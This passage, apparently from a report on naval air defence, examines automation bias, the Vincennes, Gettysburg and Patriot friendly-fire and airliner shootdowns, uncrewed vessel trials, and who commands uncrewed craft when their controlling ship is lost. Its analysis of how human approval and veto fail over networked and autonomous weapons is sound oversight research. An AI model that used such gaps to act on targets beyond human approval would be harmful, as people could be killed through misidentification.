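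The extra information still raised accuracy when the assessments agreed, from about 62% to 66%, because most of the advice was correct. In 1,000 such cases, people would accept about 69 more pieces of correct advice and miss about 31 more errors. The display therefore does more harm than good if missing an error is more than about 2.2 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. Before choosing the display, a navy would have to weigh the risk of shooting down an airliner because an operator missed an error against the risk of letting a missile through because an operator rejected correct advice.

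The experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about human vetoes. Across all conditions, participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those rejections were wrong. Every group was less accurate than the AI alone, with group accuracy between 61.8% and 66.9% compared with the AI's 75%. A veto improves decisions only if the person can tell good advice from bad or has information that the machine lacks. Trained officers may well have both advantages over these car buyers, but that would need to be tested with the actual equipment.

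### From the laboratory to the operations room

Experiments like these are valuable because the researchers know the right answer and decide when the advice will be wrong, so they can measure how often people reject wrong advice and how often they accept correct advice. Both figures are necessary, because a person who rejects all advice catches every error. When the used-car assessments agreed and participants could see that they did, participants followed 80% of the correct advice and 75% of the wrong advice, so they barely distinguished between the two.

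The automated advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft task and a quarter of the time in the used-car task, far more often than it should be in a system fit for a warship. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Officers who have seen a system work for months may therefore be worse than the experiments' participants at catching its rare mistakes.

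Rare errors also make good vetoes hard to recognise. Suppose a system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, and an officer rejects 90% of its errors but also 5% of its correct recommendations. Per 1,000 recommendations, the officer would make about 50 mistaken vetoes and an average of 0.9 justified ones, so fewer than 2% of the vetoes would be right. A navy that judged officers by their record of vetoes might teach them to stop objecting, even though this officer catches 90% of the system's errors.

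The aircraft task let Kahn and colleagues measure how often people followed wrong advice, but not how often they failed to act because the machine had given no warning. The second error matters in missile defence, where software may rank a real missile too low. Researchers could test for it by leaving some threats out of the recommendations during long simulator watches, when participants are tired and have other work.

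No experiment can fully reproduce combat. The TADMUS teams worked under time pressure in a realistic simulator, but they knew that nobody would die. Real fear might make officers defer to a machine, or hold on to a first impression as some of the TADMUS teams did. In the other experiments, participants made single judgements about still images or written profiles, with no colleagues to consult. If people miss errors in such calm conditions, that is a reason to worry about combat, but catching them there is only weak evidence that they would also catch them in combat.

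For most of these participants, the timing of the wrong advice was also random. An enemy who fed false data into a naval network would pick a moment when the officers were busy and would try to make the false contact look like one they expected to see. Detection rates measured with random errors therefore probably overstate how often officers would detect such an attack.

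## What investigations of naval and air-defence accidents found

Experiments can measure how often people accept wrong advice, but without lives at stake. Accident inquiries examine decisions that killed people or nearly did, although investigators have to reconstruct what people knew from recordings and memories. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down one of the US Navy's own jets in 2024. In both cases the captain decided to fire, and neither decision involved modern AI. But both ships relied on data links, shared tracks and IFF, and each time people elsewhere in the group saw signs that the target was not an enemy.

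### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* and a frigate were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17, an Airbus bound for Dubai took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the *Vincennes* hit the plane, killing all 290 people aboard.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He had recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system, so much of the sequence of events is certain. The airliner climbed steadily, stayed inside its air corridor and sent only a civilian IFF code, but the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

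The airliner was probably labelled a fighter because one of the ship's IFF devices correctly read a reply from a different aircraft. The device picked up replies from a chosen distance, which the operator had to change by hand as an aircraft moved. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the device remained set to the distance of Bandar Abbas as the airliner flew away. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals a long way that day, and the device apparently picked up a military reply from an aircraft on the ground there. At about 10:20, the supervisor announced a possible F-14. The main combat system never recorded a military code from the airliner.

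The ship's track numbers then created a second opportunity for confusion:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:17 | *Vincennes* detects the airliner and reports it on Link 11 as track 4474 |
| 10:18 | The frigate USS *Sides* reports the same aircraft as 4131; the system on *Vincennes* matches the two, adopts 4131 and drops 4474 |
| 10:21 | A British destroyer, HMS *Manchester*, joins the link and reports a distant friendly aircraft as 4474 |
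| 10:22 | An operator on *Vincennes* calls up 4474 for five seconds |
| 10:24:05 | The captain turns the firing key |

*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis that draws on interviews with the ship's captain, Will Rogers, explains how this could happen. Each ship had its own block of numbers, but *Sides* used one from outside its block. The Aegis system automatically replaced 4474 with 4131 without alerting anyone. It also kept an unchanging internal number for the airliner, but operators could not see it.

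According to Rogers, he asked "What is 4474 doing?" as the airliner neared 20 nautical miles, the distance at which he had said he would fire. An operator could look up an aircraft by moving a cursor to its symbol or by typing its number. The cursor would have selected the airliner, but typing 4474 brought up an American A-6 attack aircraft descending at about 450 knots over the Gulf of Oman. The answer therefore accurately described the A-6 instead of the airliner.

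The operator's read-out also gave range and identity. The A-6 was 110 nautical miles away, and *Manchester* had reported it as friendly. Rogers had asked only what the aircraft was doing, but a reply that included either fact would have exposed the mistake.

### The frigate that judged correctly

*Sides* was about 18 nautical miles from the *Vincennes* and had the airliner on radar throughout. Its commander, David Carlson, ordered his missile radar to lock on to the aircraft. A military pilot would normally react to this, but the airliner did not. The US Department of Defense's inquiry records that he judged the aircraft a "non-threat" because it would pass clear of his ship, gave off no fighter radar signals and was behaving much as earlier flights had. He also doubted that an F-14 could do much harm to a ship.

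Cox (2018), director of the US Navy's historical command, goes further in his history *The Fog of War* and says Carlson concluded that it was an airliner. Carlson kept this to himself because he assumed that the more advanced radar on *Vincennes* gave its captain a better picture. The assumption was reasonable but mistaken, because the crew of *Vincennes* had misread what their radar showed. Information was also lost within *Sides*. Two of the crew told investigators that they had recognised a regular passenger flight and reported it, but the tactical action officer did not remember hearing this.

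Meanwhile *Sides* had reported over Link 11 that its weapons were trained on the aircraft, and its crew later broadcast a warning to the pilot. Anyone on *Vincennes* who noticed these actions could easily have taken them as agreement that the aircraft was dangerous. The link carried *Sides*'s actions but not its captain's assessment of the aircraft.

The task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, agreed that *Vincennes* could fire if the aircraft ignored warnings, but he did not independently check the aircraft's identity. Because his flagship's Link 11 display was not working and he had no time to verify the report, he relied on the cruiser's claim that the aircraft was an F-14.

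### How much the track number mattered

The recordings show that the number changed, that *Manchester* reused 4474, and that somebody on *Vincennes* called it up, but not that Rogers asked his question or acted on the answer. Cox presents the exchange as fact, but Dotterway heard it from Rogers himself, in a 1990 talk and later interviews. Nobody recorded the internal voice circuit on which the crew discussed the aircraft.

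The official inquiry found that no Link 11 "track crossover" had occurred, meaning that no two aircraft carried the number 4131 at the same time. This does not rule out Rogers's explanation, because somebody could still have looked up the discarded number.

The speeds that people remembered lend some support to Rogers. One crew member recalled 445 knots, another recalled 450, and a report the ship sent that evening gave 445. The recordings never put the airliner above about 385 knots before the missiles hit, while the A-6 was flying at 448. But the same people's memories were unreliable in other ways. Several remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through only as it fell, about half a minute after the first missile hit it.

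The timing is harder to reconcile with his account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the inquiry and placed the first reports of falling altitude just after 10:23:45. The operator called up 4474 during the minute from 10:22, and it disappeared from the system about 40 seconds later, so it was gone by about 10:23:45 at the latest. Some of the crew remembered the descent starting earlier, when the aircraft was 20 to 25 miles away, which would fit his account. But the inquiry found that the altitudes Rogers heard were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away.

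The track number also cannot explain why the tactical information coordinator kept reporting a falling altitude while his own display showed it rising. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of an attack unconsciously distort the data to fit that belief. The inquiry offered a simpler possibility, that he was reading out the range, which was falling, and others mistook it for altitude. Three colleagues shared his belief, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached it independently.

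Dotterway concludes that confusion between two aircraft mattered more than stress. Roberts and Dotterway, in *The Vincennes incident*, more cautiously treat this confusion as one possible explanation in a case that may never be fully resolved. The US Department of Defense's reviewers disagreed about whether the mistaken report that the aircraft was descending affected the decision. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, while General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it "may have been pivotal".

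The crew had called the aircraft an F-14 before *Manchester* reused the number, so the swap did not cause the misidentification, though it may well have strengthened the crew's belief in it. If Crowe was right about the altitude reports, Rogers might have fired even without the swap.

### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 December 2024, American jets were returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea after strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles. At 11:25 pm UTC, the *Gettysburg*, which was responsible for the carrier group's air defence, fired a missile at an F/A-18 that the ship's crew had mistaken for a cruise missile. The jet's two aviators ejected before it was hit. The ship then fired at a second jet, but the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. According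 to Air Force Times, the crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later. According to the investigation, the crew of *Gettysburg* had struggled for weeks to tell which aircraft were friendly. The ship had repeatedly lost Link 16, the data link to the other ships and the jets, and on the night of the shooting the link was down for about three hours. It came back more than two hours before the ship fired, so the outage did not directly hide the jets at that point. But the investigators also list a problem with the Link 16 messages in which friendly units report their own positions.

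The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed worse. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of intermittent faults, which includes old IFF data remaining on screens and "IFF not correlating with CEC". The ship could therefore have an accurate track of a jet from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) but fail to attach the jet's friendly reply to it.

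The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts.

A calculation shows why the missing warning was dangerous. Suppose that 20% of the unidentified contacts approaching the group are enemy missiles and the rest are friendly aircraft. A missile never sends a friendly reply. If the equipment misses only 2% of friendly replies, getting no reply is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, and it raises the probability of a missile from 20% to about 93%. If a fault makes the equipment miss half of all friendly replies, getting no reply is only twice as likely from a missile, and the probability rises to 33%. An officer who doesn't know about the fault would be almost certain that the contact was a missile when it was probably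 friendly.

Other sources of information were also poor that night. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored the coverage only shortly before firing. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead had problems. The Navy had moved some of the strike jets to air defence at short notice, which surprised the captain. Observers aboard *Gettysburg* thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

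The ship's crew also had little recent experience working with the rest of the strike group. The ship had operated with the *Truman* on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it in the Red Sea about three days earlier, and its crew took no part in planning that day's strikes. Air Force Times quotes a strike group official who wanted a joint exercise "longer than two days", so that crews could try something, see it fail and try something else.

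At 11:25 the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on the supposed missile, the first sign of the mistake within the group. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone reports that people called for a cease-fire but were unheard or ignored. The second jet was about a minute behind the first, so an immediate order might have spared it.

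### The wider software fault

Some of the equipment problems affected more than one ship. A Navy officer told reporters that the interoperability problem with IFF "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". More than 30 American warships had taken part in sustained combat in the region. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. According to a Business Insider article reposted by Ubirata Online, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the ship's main interoperability system early in the deployment. The problems affected identification, mutual tracking and the coordination of weapons.

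The Navy therefore had evidence that the connections between its systems were failing before those failures contributed to a shootdown. Testing the radar, the IFF equipment and the network separately might not have revealed these failures.

### The Patriot shootdowns and Bode and Watts

Two accidents on land during the 2003 invasion of Iraq involved more automation. US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew, and an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. The Patriot software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad and that the aircraft's IFF had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire, could not see the wider air picture.

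The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. That approach might suit a heavy missile attack, but in the 2003 Iraq war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong.

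Bode and Watts examined the Patriot cases, Iran Air 655 and two later airliner shootdowns, over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. They argue that air-defence operators often don't understand how the system reaches its assessments, lack a good grasp of the situation and have too little time to question the output. The Tornado case fits this closely, because the software misclassified the aircraft and the crew had little means of checking the classification.

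*Vincennes* fits this pattern less well because its crew were not passive supervisors. They were short of time and misunderstood what their IFF device was reading, but they made the false identification themselves, while the combat system held the correct altitude and code. The study also looks only at failures, so it can show how limited human control contributes to accidents, but not how often crews working under the same limits make the right decision.

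### Machines, training or command

Fogarty concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed", and the recordings support this for the sensors. But the design made mistakes easy, because a track number could change without warning and the large screens that the captain used could not show altitude. Crowe recommended displaying whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

Poor training explains part of what happened on *Vincennes*. The ship had the highest readiness ratings, although it deployed early, missed two exercises designed for the region and had never been in combat. The officer who coordinated its air defence had not completed the formal qualification, and kept pressing the wrong buttons during the last two minutes. In that time, a colleague requested permission more than 20 times to assign a guidance radar, but the system rejected each request because the coordinator had not completed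 the authorisation. These delays did not lead anyone to reconsider the target.

The captain's decisions mattered too. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him to advise him and talk to the admiral by radio. This left the less experienced coordinator as little more than a console operator, and General Crist thought that it removed a double check. Crist also found that the adviser did not try to check reports that the aircraft was descending against the read-out on his own console, which would have shown it climbing. Cox reports that other captains thought Rogers had created the crisis by aggressively pursuing the gunboats into Iranian waters.

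The crew of *Sides* judged the same aircraft correctly with less advanced equipment, which shows that the available data supported the right answer. But they were not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was not flying towards them, so a better crew on *Vincennes* might still have misjudged it.

The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the *Gettysburg* accident to too little integrated training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (colleagues speaking up when they think someone is making a mistake). The summary does not mention the IFF or Link 16 faults, which makes the accident look more like a matter of human error alone than the full investigation does.

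The software fault alone does not explain the shooting either, since it also affected ships that are not known to have shot down friendly aircraft. It led to a shootdown here partly because people who knew that the ship's IFF was unreliable did not make sure that the next watch knew. The Navy had several independent opportunities to prevent the shooting. Better software would have removed the danger at its source, but a proper handover or a correct list of the aircraft still in the air might also have prevented it.

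### How the inquiries assigned responsibility

The two captains received very different verdicts. Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by Navy personnel and concluded that Rogers had acted prudently given the information he used and the time he had. Crowe went further, arguing that Iran bore the principal responsibility because it had started the gunboat battle and let an airliner fly into it. The Navy gave Rogers a medal at the end of his tour.

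The *Gettysburg* investigation found that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). It also placed some blame on people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, failing to voice concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology.

Some of the difference arises because the inquiries applied different tests. Crowe judged Rogers by what was "in his mind at the time", while the later investigators judged the captain of *Gettysburg* by "the totality of information available". Rogers would look worse under the later, stricter test, since his own ship's system showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code. The captain of *Gettysburg* would look better if he were judged as Crowe judged Rogers, because his team believed that IFF was working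 and that the friendly aircraft had landed.

Networks make this choice of test more important because they greatly increase the information available to a captain in principle. The stricter test gives commanders a reason to find out about faults before a crisis, and the investigators did say that the captain of *Gettysburg* could have understood and reduced the ship's problems. But if the same test is applied to a decision made in five seconds, an officer could be held responsible for overlooking data that nobody could have read in that time, which would be close to the "moral crumple zone" described earlier.

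The investigators also wrote that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. It is unclear whether anyone at his level faced consequences. In the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, a Navy official says measures against "operators" could range from requalification to proceedings under military law, but declines to give the results. The captain left the ship in January 2025. Some reports describe this as a dismissal, while The Washington Times says he had finished a standard two-year tour.

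### Lessons for newer systems

Neither naval case shows how officers respond to bad advice from AI. On *Vincennes* the combat system's data were right and people misread them, while on *Gettysburg* an identification was missing. Software did not reallocate targets between ships in either case. The Patriot cases are closer to automated advice, but the system classified targets by rules that engineers had written, so investigators could find the faults by reading the rules. Finding faults in a trained neural network would be much harder.

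AI systems could face almost the same problem with reused track numbers. If Rogers had typed his question into an AI assistant, it could have given a fluent, accurate account of the A-6. The safeguard would be much the same as in 1988. The reply should state the aircraft's range and identity and warn that the number had recently belonged to something else. Software agents that pass tasks to one another need the same protection, because an order to engage 4474 could otherwise be carried out against the wrong target with no person involved in the mistake.

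Data affected by an equipment fault also has to carry a warning about that fault. An AI system that combined radar tracks with IFF replies would have made the same error as the *Gettysburg* crew if it had no warning that the replies were unreliable. It could also spread the error faster by sending a high-confidence "hostile" label to every ship in the group.

Ships could avoid a repeat of Carlson's silence by automatically sending their captain's assessment with each track. If *Sides* had done this, the crew of *Vincennes* would have had a reason to recheck the track. Sharing assessments would work best if officers formed their views before seeing anyone else's.

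Approval mode did not prevent either naval shootdown, because the people who approved the shots had misidentified the aircraft. Veto mode would have required a much faster reaction than that of the *Gettysburg* group, whose order to stop firing in the Red Sea took almost five minutes. The first missile from *Vincennes* reached the airliner in 21 seconds.

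## Trials and deployments of AI systems at sea

In the accidents described above, no software divided tasks among several ships. The US Navy has been testing such software on small uncrewed boats since 2014, and in October 2026 it announced that an uncrewed vessel had deployed with an aircraft carrier's strike group for the first time. Most public information about such systems comes from navies and manufacturers, who often use "autonomous" for three different arrangements. Under remote control, a person steers the craft from elsewhere. A craft with individual autonomy selects its own actions, such as turning to avoid a ferry. In joint decision-making, several craft jointly determine what each will do, such as which one will investigate an unidentified vessel.

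| Case | What the machines did, as far as is public | Live weapons | If communications failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US boats, 2014 | Some coordinated their movements; people steered others | No firing reported | The boat stopped |
| US boats, 2016 | Chose jointly which boat would investigate | None reported | Not disclosed |
| STARTLE and SYCOIEA, 2021 | Advised officers | Yes, including the incoming missiles | Not disclosed |
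| Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning, 2026 | One real aircraft carried out a plan | None reported | Not disclosed |
| Vessel with the *Theodore Roosevelt* group, 2026 | Can navigate alone or under remote control | Not disclosed | Can switch to another link |

### The cooperating boats of 2014 and 2016

In August 2014 the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which runs the US Navy's science programmes, held two weeks of demonstrations on the James River in Virginia. It equipped small boats with CARACaS, a control kit NASA originally designed for a Mars rover. According to ONR's *The Future Is Now* (2014), up to 13 boats escorted a Navy ship and then surrounded a simulated enemy vessel.

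In *Inside the Navy's Secret Swarm Robot Experiment*, Tucker (2014) reports that a helicopter crew noticed a suspicious boat and passed on a warning. The escorts then detected the boat with radar and infrared sensors, encircled it and broadcast warnings while the ship moved away. People therefore first judged the boat suspicious, and the machines then worked out how to surround it.

It is unclear how many of the boats were cooperating. Tucker describes all 13 as uncrewed and highly autonomous, while ONR says they were under "either autonomous or remote control". Naval Technology reports that five uncrewed boats worked together, alongside crewed and remotely controlled ones. The number affects the claim by Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, then head of ONR, that one person could now do a job that had needed 40. Forty people is about three for each of 13 boats, so Klunder seems to have been counting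 the whole fleet, but one person was not doing all of that work if other people were steering eight of the boats.

The boats' equipment included a machine gun and a microwave weapon, but the Office of Naval Research required a supervising sailor to start any firing. This is a clear form of approval, although the software would already have influenced the sailor's choice by deciding which boats were close enough and how much room the target had to escape.

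Klunder said that a boat that lost contact would go "dead in the water". A stopped boat can't chase anyone, but it also can't protect the ship it is escorting. A ship moving at 10 knots would leave it 1.5 km behind in five minutes, and an enemy who jammed the radio links might stop all the escort boats at once.

By 2016 the Office of Naval Research (ONR) had added software for dividing up tasks and classifying vessels from images. Inside Defense reports that four boats patrolled a harbour-sized area of the lower Chesapeake Bay between 6 September and 3 October. When an unknown vessel entered, the boats decided among themselves which would approach it, according to ONR's *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016). That boat classified the vessel as harmless or suspicious and got others to help follow it, while the rest continued to patrol. A human supervisor received status updates.

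This is the clearest of the five cases of machines making a collective decision, but ONR's announcement does not explain how the boats chose. Suppose the boat nearest to an unknown vessel is 4 km away but is guarding the harbour entrance, and another boat is 6 km away. At 30 knots, the first would arrive in about 4.3 minutes and the second in 6.5. The choice between arriving two minutes sooner and keeping the entrance guarded would depend on priorities that somebody gave the software beforehand. A supervisor who is told only which boat is approaching the vessel would not see that trade-off.

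ONR does not say whether the supervisor could overrule the choice of boat or correct the classification. If the boat that approached had misclassified the vessel, the other boats would have used the wrong classification too. In this trial the harm would have been small, because the boats only followed the vessel. Before letting armed boats act on such a classification, a navy would at least want the supervisor to see the image it was based on.

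### Formidable Shield, 2021

In 2021, the Royal Navy tried AI software at Formidable Shield, an exercise off Scotland and Norway in which NATO warships practise missile defence. The trial involved real missiles, but the software only gave advice. The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) identifies the ships as the destroyer HMS *Dragon* and the frigate HMS *Lancaster*. They tried STARTLE, made by the company Roke, which monitors the air picture and gives operators alerts and recommendations, according to UKAuthority's *Royal Navy uses AI in at sea exercise*. They also tried SYCOIEA, the weapon-assignment aid from the Intelligent Ship experiments.

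The exercise included missiles that skim the sea at twice the speed of sound, or about 680 m/s. Under the earlier assumptions about the frigate, its crew would have about 12 seconds to fire at such a missile, so an aid that saved three or four seconds would help considerably. The British government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* claims that the software improves early detection. According to Security On Screen, it also speeds up engagements and helps commanders "select the optimum weapon or measure". Commanders apparently kept the final choice, but the published claims don't include figures for the time saved or for how often officers rejected the advice.

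It is unclear whether *Dragon* and *Lancaster* followed one SYCOIEA plan for both ships or each crew used the software only for its own ship. The first would make this a trial of collective decision-making with live missiles, and the second a trial of two decision aids. Either way, the crews knew that missiles were coming, as the American crews did in the early CEC firings, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the software would help officers recognise an airliner.

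### A plan for one aircraft, September 2026

The US Navy's Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning (CAMP) project concerns an earlier stage, when staff tell autonomous aircraft what to do. The Navy tested it in September 2026 at the Point Mugu sea range in California, during an exercise called Gray Flag. Ceder (2026) reports in *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* that staff wrote a plan, sent it to an MQ-20 Avenger drone standing in for future aircraft, and watched the drone carry it out.

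The manufacturer, General Atomics, claims much more in a press release published by Seapower Magazine, *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026). It says the software understood the commander's intent, coordinated a mixed team of uncrewed aircraft and adapted the plan "using its judgment". Both accounts may be accurate, because the exercise mixed real and simulated participants, but the MQ-20 is the only real uncrewed aircraft either identifies. The test is therefore good evidence that one aircraft could receive and follow a plan, but much weaker evidence that several could cooperate in the air, where messages arrive late and sensors fail.

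It is also unclear from the accounts who approved any changes to the plan. The Navy describes an aircraft that followed its directions, while General Atomics describes software that adjusted the plan as events unfolded. If staff approve a plan that the software can later change, they have approved only the limits they set on those changes.

CAMP may eventually let staff set those limits in detail. In April, Naval Today's *US Navy taps GA-ASI for next-gen CAMP project* (2026) reported that CAMP's planned functions included settings for rules of engagement and thresholds for AI decisions. A threshold would not protect against double counting. If staff let aircraft treat a contact as hostile only above 90% probability, two aircraft that each estimated 80% from the same radar pulse could still cross the threshold by combining their estimates as if they were independent. Neither the Navy nor General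 Atomics says whether the September flight used such settings.

General Atomics planned to connect the aircraft through Link 16, a second targeting network and Starlink satellites, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *General Atomics wins Navy CAMP project for AI-driven mission planning and autonomy*. Having three links gives some protection against failure, but the descriptions of the September test do not explain what the aircraft would have done if all three had failed. In an earlier test, described in ASDNews' *Navy Demos AI-Enabled Autonomy* (2026), the Navy and the company Shield AI flew an autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the sight of its remote-control operator. That test involved individual autonomy, and a person was apparently available to take over.

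### The vessel with the Theodore Roosevelt group

On 14 October 2026 Hung Cao, the acting US navy secretary, announced that the strike group of the carrier USS *Theodore Roosevelt* had deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel. The Navy would not say which one (Vincent, 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*). It was almost certainly *Seahawk*, a 145-ton trimaran, because its manufacturer, Leidos, had said in a release on 8 September that the vessel was operating with the group (Seapower Magazine, 2026, *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group*).

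*Seahawk* appears to support both remote control and individual autonomy. A Navy photograph from April, Plummer's *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (2026), shows a sailor operating it through a "local teleoperated control system". According to Leidos, it can also follow the collision regulations, stay out of restricted areas and keep to its route without GPS. A related vessel, *Sea Hunter*, sailed more than 2,000 nautical miles from Hawaii to California autonomously. These abilities concern navigation and do not show that a vessel can tell a warship from a trawler.

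None of these accounts describes *Seahawk* making a decision jointly with other ships. Leidos says only that the ship works within the group's communications and command arrangements. Bryan Clark, a retired submarine officer at the Hudson Institute, told Breaking Defense that *Seahawk* would probably gather intelligence and could serve as a sensor far from the carrier (*A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*). In that role, *Seahawk* would resemble the uncrewed vessel in the example task group. It would choose no targets, but officers elsewhere might fire at tracks that only its sensors could confirm. It is not publicly known whether the Navy lets *Seahawk*'s data into the network used for firing.

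The Navy also has not disclosed whether the vessel is armed. Cao's comment, "Imagine having more guns out there", could describe this vessel or a future one. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research institute RAND, thought in June that the Navy was probably not ready to fire weapons from *Seahawk*. However, the Navy has fired from a similar vessel, *Ranger*. Its builder, Leidos, says that *Ranger* launched an SM-6 missile in a 2021 test, but does not say who gave the order or from where.

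The Navy presents the deployment as an experiment. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commands surface ships in the Pacific, said in February that the Navy would try a different pairing with each strike group (Breaking Defense, *Navy to experiment with tailored force pairing with Theodore Roosevelt deployment*, 2026). The carrier had reached the Middle East by 23 November (Ceder, *USS Theodore Roosevelt replaces USS George Washington in the Middle East*, 2026). *Seahawk* is slower than the carrier and may not have kept up.

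Navies routinely keep the sensors and weapons of deployed ships secret, so the Navy's silence is not evidence that *Seahawk* is more or less autonomous than the Navy says. But it does mean outsiders cannot check whether anyone supervises the vessel continuously.

### If the controlling ship is lost

Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026) reports that *Seahawk* can switch to another communications path when its main link fails. A backup link is little use if there is no operator to connect to. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* (November 2026) asks what happens to uncrewed craft when an enemy destroys the ship that controls them. The Navy does not appear to have answered this publicly.

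When the captain of a crewed warship is killed, the next officer takes command, and the ship's orders and people who understand the situation are still aboard. An uncrewed vessel has no officer aboard to take command. Another ship can take over only if it has the control equipment, the access codes, trained operators and the authority to command the vessel. That ship's captain also needs to know what the vessel has been told to do.

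Suppose a destroyer's captain has approved an attack by an armed uncrewed vessel, and a missile then disables the destroyer. Control of the vessel passes to a frigate in the same group. The frigate's captain may not know about the approval, or may have better evidence that the target is a merchant ship. If the approval stays in force, the frigate's captain becomes responsible for an attack that someone else approved. Cancelling the approval automatically would be safer if the target is a merchant ship, but it could leave the group undefended if the target is a warship about to fire.

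The uncrewed vessel may also be unable to determine whether the destroyer has sunk, lost its antennas or gone silent to avoid detection. If the frigate takes over after two minutes and the destroyer reconnects after ten, both captains may believe they are in command. Waiting longer before the handover makes this less likely, but leaves the vessel without a commander for longer.

Stopping the vessel, as ONR did in 2014, was reasonable on a river because someone could soon collect it. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, has pointed out that uncrewed systems that worked on land in Ukraine would face "5,000nmi of Pacific". At 15 knots, that crossing takes two weeks. A vessel that stopped halfway might drift for days, and an enemy could tow it away along with its software and any weapons.

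The Navy is still working out who should command its uncrewed vessels, even in normal operations. In his February guidance to the fleet, Caudle acknowledged that there was no model yet for fitting robotic systems into decisions about where forces go, according to Breaking Defense. He has suggested a single commander for them, while Martin would prefer to leave them with the existing naval communities so that more sailors learn to use them. The sailor in the April photograph belonged to Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 13, a specialist unit. Specialists probably run the vessel better than a destroyer's ordinary crew would, but if they all sail on one ship, losing it would also mean losing the people best able to take control of the vessel from elsewhere.

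The USS *Theodore Roosevelt* is the first aircraft carrier with a fully certified control centre for the MQ-25, a drone that human pilots will control from the ship, according to TWZ's *USS Theodore Roosevelt is the first carrier with a drone control center*. If the carrier were hit, a second centre on another ship could take over, provided the Navy had decided which centre was in charge.

Caudle seems to recognise that equipment alone is not enough. In September, when the Navy opened a centre in Virginia to train sailors to use robotic systems, he wrote in a message that "a prototype is not combat power" and that it still needs authorities and command relationships, among other things (Ceder, *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat*, 2026). A draft defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Navy to confirm that it has worked out how to operate an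 uncrewed vessel before accepting one.

Seven companies are testing medium-sized vessels for the US Navy, which wants a range of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots with up to 25 tonnes of payload. In The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026), Josh Richards argues that such voyages demonstrate the vessels' engineering, but that only repeated work alongside other ships will show how commanders can use them when communications degrade. There may be little time for that work, since in January the Navy expected to have 11 medium vessels by 2027 and more than 30 by 2030, according to the Australian Naval Institute's *US set to deploy two drone vessels*.

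## Proposals for dividing authority between commanders and networked systems

Once a missile has disabled the ship that controls an uncrewed vessel, it is too late to decide who may stop that vessel's attack. Researchers have proposed several ways to settle such questions beforehand, but they disagree about what commanders should approve in advance and how much a machine may then work out for itself. None of the researchers reports testing a proposal with a group of armed ships, so the case for each rests mostly on argument, fictional scenarios and small trials.

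### Advance control directives

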